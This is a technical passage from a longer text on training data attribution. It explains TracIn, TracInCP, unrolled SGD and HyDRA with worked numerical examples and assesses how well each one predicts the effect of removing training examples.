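When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the query. The approximation error at each step is of order $\eta_t^2$.

This form still needs the parameters at every step and a record of every batch. TracInCP, the version that most people use, evaluates the product at $C$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1}, \dots, \theta_{t_C}$ instead, and does so for every training example:

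$$\text{TracInCP}_i = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\, \nabla\phi(\theta_{t_c})^\top \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_{t_c}).$$

The derivation assumes that each example appears exactly once between two checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant over that interval. In practice, checkpoints are often dozens of epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the data), so the scores no longer add up to the change in loss. Pruthi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the approximation ignores the order of the batches, which would differ in another run anyway. They also note that the formula gives a score to an example the model never trained on, as if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Removing such an example would change nothing, so the score cannot estimate the effect of removal.

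### A run of two steps

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ that starts at 0, and it is trained with a learning rate of 0.5 on two examples, each used once. Example A has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$ and example B has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$. The query's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, which is 4.5 at the start.

1. SGD uses A. Its gradient at 0 is −2, so $\theta$ moves to 1 and the query's loss falls to 2.
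2. SGD uses B. Its gradient at 1 is −3, so $\theta$ moves to 2.5 and the query's loss falls to 0.125.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal TracIn | 2.5 | 1.875 | 4.375 |
| First-order TracIn | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| TracInCP, one checkpoint after step 2 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Rise in final loss if the example is left out | 0.375 | 1.875 | 2.25 |

The ideal scores add up to 4.375, the total drop in the loss. The first-order scores are too high because the steps are large. With a learning rate of 0.05, A's step would lower the loss by 0.295, close to the formula's 0.300. TracInCP gives A a slightly negative score, which makes it an opponent. By the end of training $\theta$ has passed A's target of 2, so a step on A would now move $\theta$ back toward 2, away from the query's target of 3.

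### Why the scores do not predict removal

For B, the ideal score equals the effect of removal, because no updates follow B's. For A, the score is 2.5 but the effect of removal is only 0.375. Without A's step, B's gradient would have been −4 instead of −3, and the second update would have moved the parameter by 2 instead of 1.5, making up for half of A's missing step. Later updates can reduce an example's effect like this, or amplify it where the loss curves downwards. Each update scales the effect by a factor that depends on the learning rate and the Hessian, and TracIn omits this factor.

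The score can also have the wrong sign. If the query's target were 2.2 instead of 3, A would have the higher ideal score of the two, 1.7, but removing it would have lowered the final loss from 0.045 to 0.020. Pushing $\theta$ up helped at the start, when $\theta$ was far too small, but by the end $\theta$ is too large. TracIn multiplies each training gradient by the query gradient at the time of the update, but the effect on the finished model depends on the query gradient at the end of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd make this comparison with HyDRA, which, unlike TracIn, estimates the effect of removal by following the updates. Without its Hessian terms and ignoring weight decay, HyDRA reduces to TracIn's sum with the final query gradient in place of the earlier ones.

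Pruthi and colleagues defend TracIn's difference from leave-one-out by arguing that leave-one-out is the worse measure when the data contain copies or near-copies, since deleting one copy is likely to have no effect even though the copies together matter. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) uses both kinds of measure and describes TracIn as crediting an example for the effect it actually had during training.

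If a second copy of A replaces B in the two-step run, the query's loss falls by 2.5 in the first step and by 0.875 in the second. Leaving out either copy raises the final loss by only 0.875, while leaving out both raises it by 3.375, the sum of their TracIn scores. This supports the argument by Pruthi and colleagues, but the first copy scores nearly three times as high as the second only because it came first. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that such differences can reach several orders of magnitude. TracInCP avoids the problem because it evaluates both copies at the same checkpoints.

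A more serious objection is that the agreement with joint removal disappears as soon as training continues. If B follows the two copies, their scores still sum to 3.375, but removing both now raises the final loss by only 0.47. Near-copies are a good reason to test the removal of groups, as the LDS does, but not to give up on predicting removal. On the LDS, TracIn later scored lower than SOURCE, which approximates the effect of subsequent updates.

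### The original experiments

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by using it to find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, each to the wrong class to which a correctly trained model assigned the highest probability, and trained ResNet-56, an image classifier, on the result. Then they ranked the training images by self-influence, which is an example's score when the example itself is the query. The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the altered images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method that writes a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. The influence functions used only the last layer, as did TracInCP, because the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation. The comparison was fair in that respect, but it is weak evidence about influence functions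 for a whole network.

For self-influence, the product of the two gradients is the squared length of one gradient. TracInCP therefore ranked the images by the size of their last-layer gradients at nine points in training, which is close to ranking them by loss. The final network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, and so at least 96% of the wrong ones. By then few altered images can have had large gradients, so a method that uses only the final parameters had little information for finding them. The earlier checkpoints came from before the network had memorized the wrong labels, which probably explains much of TracInCP's advantage. Using the path therefore helped to find wrong labels, but this doesn't show that the scores predict how removing one image affects another.

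The researchers also tested a network for handwritten digits that was small enough, at 240,000 parameters, for them to apply both TracIn and influence functions to all the parameters. TracIn again found more of the wrong labels than influence functions, and the step-by-step version did slightly better than TracInCP. For 100 test images and every update, the researchers also compared the first-order prediction for the whole batch with the actual change in loss, and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation for a single step, but it does not test how TracIn divides the change among the examples in the batch, or anything that happens after the step.

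TracIn's results depended on which checkpoints were used. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint from epoch 30 was better at finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and the one from epoch 150 was better at finding mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. On the digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than the last one did, and checkpoints where the loss was falling fast were more useful than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny.

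Later users often took a single checkpoint anyway. *FASTTRACK* (2024), which traces facts in a language model's output to training texts, reports that adding checkpoints takes more compute and often brings no improvement. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) describes using only the last checkpoint as common. The score then ignores the training path and is just the influence function without its inverse Hessian, a simplification that gave Koh and Liang misleading results for their images of 7s. In a direct test in 2026, a single-checkpoint gradient product scored near zero.

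Even a sum over several checkpoints can miss a brief effect. If a model learns an example soon after one checkpoint, the example's gradient may be close to zero by the next, and the sum then omits the updates in which the example mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that using selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

### Examples with large gradients

The product of two gradients can be large because they point the same way or because one of them is very long. A training gradient of length 100 that is almost perpendicular to the query gradient, with a cosine of 0.05, contributes more than five times as much as one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, gradient lengths within a training set can vary by several orders of magnitude. Badly fitted examples tend to have long gradients, so they often appear near the top of the list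 for every query. Pruthi and colleagues noticed this, and filtered out the examples that the model misclassified before listing the most influential training texts and images for individual queries.

The usual repair divides each gradient by its length, which turns the product into a cosine:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\, \frac{\nabla\phi(\theta_{t_c})^\top \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_{t_c})}{\lVert\nabla\phi(\theta_{t_c})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_{t_c})\rVert}.$$

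The cosine ignores gradient length, even though an example with a longer gradient moves the parameters further, and the scores are no longer shares of a change in loss. The ranking may still improve. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on a mixture of four small datasets, then retrained it without each one in turn for the same number of steps. Two of the datasets contained the same task as the queries, and the other two contained a different task. TracIn, with a checkpoint every 128 steps of a 512-step run, ranked the two relevant datasets above the others, but it put the one that matched the queries in both task and answer format below the one that matched only in task. The cosine from the last checkpoint alone put all four in the right order.

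The same happened with a second mixture. Calculated from the published values, the correlation between estimated and actual effects is 0.72 and 0.66 for TracIn in the two mixtures, and 0.83 and 0.97 for the cosine. Four datasets per mixture is a small sample, but in this test correcting for length helped more than using the extra checkpoints.

### Which layers to include

Many implementations save time by using only the last layer's gradients. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), including two of TracIn's inventors, argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that this is the wrong layer for text classifiers because the examples' effects cancel out. Some parameters receive gradients from nearly every example, but these point in opposing directions, so the individual scores are large while the parameters hardly move. They measured this cancellation by summing the lengths of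 all the examples' gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, and dividing by the distance the parameters travelled.

In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, this ratio was 6.6 times as high for the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) as for the weights. Only 102 of the network's more than 21,000 parameters were biases, not counting the word embeddings, yet leaving the biases out of the gradient product made the scores much better at identifying influential examples. Removing a query's top proponents and retraining lowered the model's output for the correct class by an average of 0.065 when the scores left out the biases, compared with 0.036 when they included them.

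The last layer has a similar problem, because it processes different texts in much the same way. The average cosine between the gradients of two different examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Removing the proponents chosen by first-layer gradients lowered the output for the correct class by 0.077, compared with 0.016 for those chosen by last-layer gradients and 0.065 for those chosen using all layers together.

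Yeh and colleagues therefore developed TracIn-WE, which uses only the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input of the network. BERT-base has 23 million word-embedding parameters, but the gradient is zero for every word that does not occur in the text, so the product involves only words that both texts contain. The product also depends on the context of those words, because the gradient reaches the embeddings through all the higher layers. For example, the word "not" contributed 0.34 to the gradient product for two sentences that both used it as a negation, but −0.05 when the second sentence used it in "not only".

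The researchers tested TracIn-WE on a BERT model that recognized toxic comments. For each of 40 test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 of the top proponents from the training data and retrained the model ten times for each number. The output for the correct class fell by an average of 0.100 when TracIn-WE chose the proponents and 0.013 when they were chosen using the last layer. TracIn-WE can still compare texts with no ordinary words in common, because every input shares the same opening and closing markers. When the researchers chose proponents only from the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap, and kept the embeddings fixed during training, the output fell by 0.018 with TracIn-WE and 0.006 with the last layer.

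These results come from actually removing training examples, so they are stronger evidence than a search for wrong labels. However, they cover only the top of the ranking, and the BERT tests did not include a version with all layers. Yeh and colleagues caution that the finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text, or where training changes only the last layer. *FASTTRACK*, which used a language model that generates text, also got its best TracIn results from an early layer, the first in the encoder.

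### Momentum and Adam

The derivation of TracIn assumes plain SGD, but language models normally train with Adam or a variant of it. These optimizers use momentum, so each update also contains a decaying share of earlier gradients, and an example keeps moving the parameters in later steps whose batches do not include it. Adam also divides each entry of the update by a running estimate of that entry's usual size, which can reverse the sign of a score. If the usual sizes of two entries are 10 and 0.1, Adam changes the product in the earlier two-parameter example from 0.9 to −0.9, as the inverse Hessian did.

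*LESS* (2024), a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, replaces the training gradient by the direction of the Adam step,

$$\Gamma(z_i;\theta_t) = \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \epsilon}},$$

where $m_{t+1}$ and $v_{t+1}$ are the running averages of the gradient and of its square after an update on $z_i$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and all operations apply entry by entry. It then takes the cosine between this direction and the query gradient, after random projection, and weights each checkpoint by the average learning rate between checkpoints, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains. The running averages depend on all the earlier batches, so one has to save them with the parameters, which triples the size of a checkpoint. *LESS* obtains them from a preliminary training run.

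*dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for attribution in large language models, treats *LESS* as TracIn with preconditioned gradients and cosine similarity, and offers the same correction for every PyTorch optimizer that works entry by entry. The correction makes the direction of each step more accurate but, like TracIn, does not follow the step's effect through later updates.

### What a query costs

TracInCP requires $C$ gradients for every training example and $C$ more for each query. The training gradients need to be computed only once if they can be stored. Each query then takes $nC$ dot products. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, nine checkpoints and 50,000 images required 450,000 training gradients, as many as in nine epochs of training. Step-by-step TracIn would have needed the gradients from all 270 epochs, or 13.5 million.

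Storage is the harder part. One full gradient of GPT-2 small takes about half a gigabyte at four bytes per entry, so 50,000 training texts would need 25 terabytes for each checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues shrink the gradients by random projection, which TRAK later used too. The dot product of two projected gradients is an unbiased estimate of the original dot product, and longer vectors make the estimate less noisy. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, they used the last layer of a ResNet-50 at three checkpoints and vectors of 1,472 numbers. Storing one vector for each image at each checkpoint takes about 23 gigabytes.

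A fully connected layer allows a further saving without any approximation. Its gradient for a single input is $g a^\top$, where $g$ and $a$ are the output gradient and the input that EK-FAC also uses, so the product of two such gradients is

$$(g^\top g')\,(a^\top a').$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

Projection is unnecessary if training changes only a few parameters. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) applied TracIn to prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of input vectors and leaves the language model unchanged. The gradients had 8,192 entries for a model with 62 billion parameters. Restricting the product to these entries lost nothing, because tuning changed no other parameters.

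One can join the short vectors from all checkpoints into a single vector per training example. A TracInCP score is then one dot product, and standard software for approximate nearest-neighbour search can find the highest scores without going through the whole training set. A new query needs $C$ gradients and a search, but no backward pass through the training run. The ideal form, by contrast, requires the query's loss before and after every update, so one must either choose all the queries before training starts or keep the parameters from all $T$ steps.

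## Unrolled SGD: following an example's effect through every later update

TracIn leaves out how later updates change an example's effect. Unrolling follows the effect through those updates by differentiating each one in turn. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) used this idea to estimate the effect of single training examples.

Hara and colleagues define counterfactual SGD as a repeat of the run with the place of $z_i$ left empty. The SGD-influence of $z_i$ is the resulting difference in the final parameters, $\theta_T^{\setminus i} - \theta_T$. This compares two runs of the same length, so neither has to reach a minimum. They estimate the SGD-influence from the original run alone.

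### Deriving the formula

Let $r_t = \partial \theta_t / \partial w_i$ be the response at step $t$, meaning the rate at which the parameters change as $z_i$ gets more weight. The initial parameters don't depend on the data, so $r_0 = 0$. Differentiating the weighted SGD update at the point where all weights are 1 gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t \;-\; \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\mathbb{1}[i \in \mathcal{B}_t]\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

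The last term is the example's direct push, which occurs only when the minibatch contains it. The other term is what happens to the pushes it gave before. If the parameters have already shifted by $r_t$, the average gradient of the minibatch changes by $H_t r_t$, and the update passes on this change multiplied by the learning rate. Applying the rule from the first step to the last gives

$$r_T = -\sum_{t:\, i \in \mathcal{B}_t} \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

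The score is $\tau_i = \nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top r_T$, and $-r_T$ estimates the SGD-influence. Each term of the sum corresponds to one use of the example, so a single term estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, and the full sum estimates the effect of removing the example from the whole run.

In the two-step run from the TracIn example, the second update multiplied A's shift of 1 by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. So unrolling predicts that removing A lowers the final parameter by 0.5, from 2.5 to 2, which is exactly right. It is also right about B, because no later update changes B's shift of 1.5.

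Unrolling predicts the changes in the query's loss less accurately, giving 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B when the true values are 0.375 and 1.875. The error comes from the query's loss rather than the path, because that loss gets steeper as the parameter moves away from the query's target. Evaluating the query's loss at the shifted parameters would remove the error. With the query's target at 2.2, where ideal TracIn had the wrong sign for A, unrolling predicts a change of −0.15, which has the correct sign but is too large, since the true change is −0.025.

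### One backward pass for each query

Tracking $r_t$ separately for every training example would take far too much memory in a large model. Hara and colleagues avoid this by working backwards. They start with the query gradient, $u = \nabla\phi(\theta_T)$, and go through the updates from the last to the first. At step $t$ they

1. add $-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\, u^\top \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$ to the score of each example in the minibatch, and
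2. replace $u$ by $u - \eta_t H_t u$.

The matrix $H_t$ doesn't have to be stored in memory, because $H_t u$ is the gradient of the dot product between $u$ and the minibatch gradient. One backward pass through the training steps gives the scores of all $n$ examples for one query. TracIn's step-by-step sum has the same form apart from its sign, but uses the query gradient at each step in place of $u$.

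The procedure needs the parameters from every step, which one must save or recompute, and each new query needs a new pass. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, the forward version can update $r_t$ alongside the parameters during training, without saving any earlier step. The result can be used for every query, but only for one training example, or one group chosen in advance.

### A worked example

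Suppose a model has two parameters and its average training loss is quadratic, with curvature 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. It trains for 100 steps, each on the full dataset, with a learning rate of 0.1. One of the $n$ training examples has a constant gradient $g = (g_1, g_2)$, so its loss is linear and all the curvature comes from the other examples. The query's gradient $q = (q_1, q_2)$ is also constant.

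In each direction, every step adds 0.1 to the response and multiplies what was already there by $1 - 0.1\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature. In the steep direction, the total goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on. It levels off at 1, where each step takes away as much as it adds. In the flat direction, each step takes away only a thousandth, so the total keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of steps. Summing the series gives

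$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \frac{1}{n}\big(F(1)\,q_1 g_1 + F(0.01)\,q_2 g_2\big), \qquad F(\sigma) = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\sigma)^T}{\sigma}.$$

This is the exact effect of removing the example, because the updates are linear in both the parameters and the example's weight, and the query is linear too. The influence function and TracIn give the same expression with different factors in place of $F$.

| Method | Factor in the steep direction | Factor in the flat direction |
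|---|---|---|
| Influence function, $1/\sigma$ | 1 | 100 |
| TracIn, $\eta T$ | 10 | 10 |
| Unrolling, $F(\sigma)$ | 1.00 | 9.52 |

The influence function is accurate in the steep direction but not in the flat one, where it treats training as finished when it has barely begun. TracIn overcounts in the steep direction instead, because it adds up all 100 pushes without accounting for the later updates that undid most of them.

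Either error can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the training gradient is $(1, 1)$. If the query's gradient is $(1, -0.05)$, removing the example raises the query's loss by $0.52/n$, so the example was helping. TracIn gives $9.5/n$, which has the right sign but is 18 times too large, while the influence function gives $-4/n$, which has the wrong sign. If the query's gradient is $(1, -0.2)$ instead, the true effect is $-0.90/n$. TracIn gives $8/n$ and the influence function gives $-19/n$, so only the influence function has the right sign.

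The factors also depend on when training stops. In each cell below, the steep direction comes first.

| Steps | Influence function | TracIn | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 100 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 / 100 | 1 / 1 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 / 100 | 10 / 10 | 1.00 / 9.52 |
| 1,000 | 1 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 1.00 / 63.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 / 100 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1.00 / 100 |

Unrolling equals TracIn after one step and the influence function after 10,000. In between, its factor is close to the smaller of the other two, except where they are about the same size. A real network's directions have a huge range of curvatures, so it may have finished training in some while hardly having started in others. Unrolling is close to the influence function in the finished directions and to TracIn in the ones that have hardly started, so it accounts for early stopping without a separate correction.

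### When an example appears, and what comes after it

Suppose the model uses an example once and then takes 50 further steps. Only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, of that update's effect survives in the steep direction, while $0.999^{50}$, or 95%, survives in the flat one. Over the 100-step run, the last seven updates therefore supply more than half of the response in the steep direction, while the first 50 supply 49% of the response in the flat direction. Two identical examples can thus have very different scores if SGD uses one early and the other late, but only to the extent that the query depends on steep directions.

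In directions where the loss curves downwards, an early change to the parameters grows instead of fading. With a curvature of −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the change by 1.01, so after 100 steps it is 2.7 times as large.

The learning-rate schedule enters the formula twice, since it sets both the size of the example's own update and how quickly later updates shrink its effect. Suppose the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 after step 50. An update made just before the drop keeps 61% of its effect in the steep direction over the remaining 50 steps, compared with 0.5% if the rate had stayed at 0.1. For the same gradient, it contributes about six times as much to the final parameters as the very last update, made at the lower rate. Neither the final parameters nor a list of the examples used in the run would show this difference.

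Training in stages works the same way. An example from the first stage contributes no gradients after that stage ends, but its response still passes through the second stage, where the Hessians come from different data. Suppose the 100 steps above are the first stage, and 50 more follow on a dataset whose loss has the two curvatures swapped. The response factors change from 1.00 and 9.52 to 0.95 and 0.05. The second stage has erased most of the example's effect in the direction where the new loss curves more steeply, and little of it in the other. Bae and colleagues note that unrolling can therefore attribute a language model's behaviour to data from an earlier stage of training.

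The formulas above are for plain SGD. An optimizer such as AdamW also carries part of an example's effect in its internal state, so the recursion has to include that state.

### When unrolling and influence functions agree

Unrolling would give the influence function if the gradient and the Hessian stayed the same throughout a very long run. Hara and colleagues point out that, with both fixed at their final values, the recursion for the response is essentially the iteration in LiSSA, the stochastic solver Koh and Liang use for the inverse Hessian product. In real training the gradients and Hessians change, so it isn't obvious that the two methods should ever agree.

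Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that they do under certain conditions. They consider SGD that draws each minibatch independently of the others and converges to a local minimum $\theta^\star$. The response then approaches

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{+}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^\star) + r_{\text{flat}},$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in the directions with curvature and ignores the rest. The remainder $r_{\text{flat}}$ lies entirely in directions with no curvature. It depends on the history of the run and need not settle down. If SGD converges to a saddle point instead, one would expect the response to grow without limit. The theorem has six conditions.

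| Condition | In practice |
|---|---|
| The Hessian of the training loss and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly | ReLU networks break it, because their gradients jump |
| The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares do not | A constant rate breaks the second part, and a schedule that reaches zero after a fixed number of steps breaks the first |
| The parameters and the response stay bounded | It can fail for a classifier that fits every label without weight decay, since larger parameters keep lowering the loss |
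| At the minima, the example's gradient has no component in directions without curvature | It holds if the flatness comes from a symmetry that the example's loss shares, but not in general |
| The nonzero curvatures at the minima do not come arbitrarily close to zero | Doubtful for large networks, which usually have many tiny eigenvalues |
| Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges quickly and uniformly | Hard to check |

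Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the last condition the most technically meaningful, and stress that the conditions together are much weaker than the strong convexity the usual derivation requires. The theorem allows the loss to have many minima and flat directions. For generalized linear models such as logistic regression, the remainder $r_{\text{flat}}$ is zero throughout training, so the agreement in the limit is exact.

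The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The worked example converges with a constant learning rate because full-batch training has no noise for a shrinking rate to suppress. The greater obstacle in practice is that convergence can be slow. In the example's flat direction, the response takes about 4,600 steps to come within 1% of its limit. If the curvature were 0.0001, it would take about 460,000 steps, and an actual training run may stop long before that.

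Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a regression problem, predicting concrete strength. The correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher at lower learning rates. The query gradients had almost no component in the directions without curvature, so the remainder hardly affected the predictions. The model was small and trained for a long time, so the result is weak evidence about a language model trained on most of its text only once.

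### How accurate is the estimate?

Unrolling is a first-order approximation even when it uses every step. It assumes that the other examples' gradients change in proportion to the shift in the parameters. It also keeps the removed example's curvature in the Hessian of each minibatch that contained it, although a run without the example would not include that curvature. Both errors are small if the parameters shift only slightly.

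Hara and colleagues prove two error bounds for a run that uses each example once. If every example's loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is low enough, the error stays below a fixed multiple of an upper limit on the effect itself. This multiple is at least $\sqrt{2}$, so a prediction that removal changes nothing would also satisfy the bound. For other losses, with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the bound grows exponentially with $\sqrt{T}$. A run 100 times as long has an exponent ten times as large, so the theory guarantees little about long training runs of neural networks. The second bound also contains a constant for how fast the Hessian changes. This constant is zero for a quadratic loss, which is why the worked example has no error.

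The experiments are more informative. Hara and colleagues took 200 training examples from each of three datasets: census records, newsgroup posts about PC or Mac hardware, and handwritten 1s and 7s. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with two layers of eight units. They then ran counterfactual SGD for each of the 200 examples and compared the results with the estimates from unrolling and from Koh and Liang's influence functions. The query was the average loss on a validation set, linearized at the final parameters, so the test covers errors in following the training path but not errors from the query's curvature.

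They repeated this for 100 random choices of the data and compared the true and estimated influences using Kendall's tau and the Jaccard index. Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of examples, and a value of 0.45 means that 72.5% of pairs are in the right order. The Jaccard index is the number of examples shared by the true and estimated sets of the 20 most influential examples (ten positive and ten negative), divided by the size of their union.

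| Data and model | Tau, unrolling | Tau, influence functions | Jaccard, unrolling | Jaccard, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Newsgroups, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Digits, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Census, neural network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Newsgroups, neural network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
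| Digits, neural network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Unrolling was more accurate in every case, even for logistic regression, where influence functions should work best, though those runs lasted only 5 to 20 epochs and probably had not converged. The neural network comparison may be somewhat unfair to influence functions, because the researchers added a damping constant of 1.0 to the Hessian. The networks trained for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, as in the worked example, where this much damping would cut the influence function's factor in the flat direction from 100 to 0.99, far below the correct 9.52. A smaller constant might have produced better scores.

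The first-order approximation is the most likely cause of the drop from about 0.95 to 0.45. Both runs in each comparison share their initialization and minibatches, which rules out random seeds, and the estimate used every step and exact Hessian-vector products. Each minibatch had only 20 examples, so removing one took away 5% of an update, and the resulting shift may have been too large for a linear prediction.

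Noise becomes a problem again if the target is the average over training runs. In a test by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, unrolled predictions for removing single examples had a near-zero correlation with the outcomes of individual runs, but the averages over many seeds agreed clearly. They also warn that training can be chaotic even with a fixed seed, so that a tiny change in the data leads to a different minimum, which no derivative along the original path can predict. Leaving the removed example's place in the minibatch empty avoids one cause of this, because shortening the dataset would change which examples share each later batch.

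### Retracing only the last epoch

For larger models, Hara and colleagues ran the backward pass through only the last epoch. They tested this on convolutional networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, each trained for 20 epochs in minibatches of 64. CIFAR-10 had 40,000 images left for training, so an epoch was 625 updates. This shortcut therefore needs 625 sets of parameters instead of 12,500.

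The experiment tested whether removing the training images that most harmed validation loss would improve the model. Over 30 random splits of the data, removing 10 to 1,000 images significantly lowered test error for the digits, and removing 10 to 100 did so for CIFAR-10. The last-epoch version did about as well as the full pass, and both did better than influence functions. Two outlier detectors brought no significant improvement. One tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while unrolling picked images with confusing shapes. Hara and colleagues conclude that retracing one epoch is enough in practice.

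The main experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The retraining kept the selected images for the first 19 epochs and removed them only from the last. The last-epoch version estimates exactly this effect, so the test could not reveal what that version leaves out. In the worked example, the last 5 of the 100 steps account for 41% of the response in the steep direction and only 5% in the flat one. A score from the last epoch alone therefore has errors in both size and direction, and the missing part is mostly the lasting effect of early training.

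The shortcut may be good enough for finding harmful images, which probably push the model in similar ways in every epoch. It cannot work for data that the last epoch does not contain. Bae and colleagues raise this objection for training in several stages, where every example from an earlier stage would get a score of zero. They also report that, as far as they knew, the largest model anyone had applied full unrolling to by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters.

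### Dropping the Hessian: HyDRA

Another way to save computation is to keep all the steps and simplify each of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, set the Hessian of the training loss to zero. Only weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero at a rate $\lambda$, then reduces earlier effects:

$$r_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\, r_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\mathbb{1}[i \in \mathcal{B}_t]\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

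They give a similar rule for SGD with momentum. The method computes $r_T$ forwards during training and stores it, so the score for any query is the dot product of the query's gradient and $r_T$. Scoring a new query therefore takes little computation, but the method must store a vector as long as the parameters for each training example. With 60,000 training images, the vectors for LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 61,706 parameters, take up about 15 gigabytes.

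Omitting Hessian-vector products cut the time needed to track 20,000 images through a single epoch from about 49 hours to about 3 minutes for a network of 176,000 parameters.

In the worked example, which has no weight decay, HyDRA's factors are 10 and 10, the same as TracIn's. The approximation costs little in the flat direction and makes the steep one ten times too large. Chen and colleagues argue that the error is nevertheless under control, and prove a bound for full-batch gradient descent. If training converges, the learning rate never rises and the exact response stays below some length $M$, the error in the response is less than

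$$L M\,\frac{\eta_1}{\eta_t \lambda},$$

where $L$ limits the curvature of the loss. The weight decay in the denominator makes this a very loose guarantee. With $L = 1$, a constant learning rate and a typical weight decay of 0.0005, it allows an error 2,000 times as long as $M$, the limit on the response itself. Lowering the learning rate during training loosens it further.

According to a second theorem in the same paper, the error vanishes if the learning rate decays exponentially. This is hard to reconcile with the recursion. Suppose a model has one parameter with a curvature of 1, a weight decay of 0.001, and an example whose gradient is constant. If the learning rate starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 10% at every step, the exact response factor settles at 0.64 and HyDRA's at 1.00. The gap remains because the learning rate falls too fast for later updates to close it.

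The measured errors were much smaller than the bound allows. Chen and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, for 200 epochs and followed 500 training images with and without the Hessian. The average distance between the two responses levelled off at 0.74 after about 70 epochs, though this is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the responses. HyDRA's ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with that of exact unrolling, compared with 0.820 for influence functions, and its scores had the wrong sign for 1.4% of the images, compared with 13% for influence functions.

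HyDRA also cleaned up data better than influence functions did. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, discarding the 80% of images with the worst scores and retraining gave 72% accuracy with HyDRA and 42% with influence functions. But this is still a test of finding wrong labels, and the correlation of 0.986 only shows agreement with another estimate.

In an appendix to their paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues did compare HyDRA with the results of retraining, also on Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that approximating the Hessian accurately is important for good attribution. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* later found that a more accurate solver improves SOURCE, which is consistent with this conclusion.

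The two results for Fashion-MNIST could both be right if steep directions mattered little for the network and scores that Chen and colleagues studied. They compared HyDRA with exact unrolling in only one setting, and the bound gives no reason to expect such close agreement with another network or learning rate. The comparison with retraining is better evidence of what removing data does, although it too covers only one dataset.

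## Exact unrolling for one query: REPLAY and MAGIC

Retracing only the last epoch and dropping the Hessian both make unrolling practical by discarding part of the derivative. A full backward pass keeps the whole derivative, but it needs the parameters from every training step, which are too much to store for a large model. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) avoided this storage problem with an algorithm called REPLAY. The same year, Ilyas and Engstrom used REPLAY to build MAGIC, which scores all the training examples for one query without approximating any step of the run.

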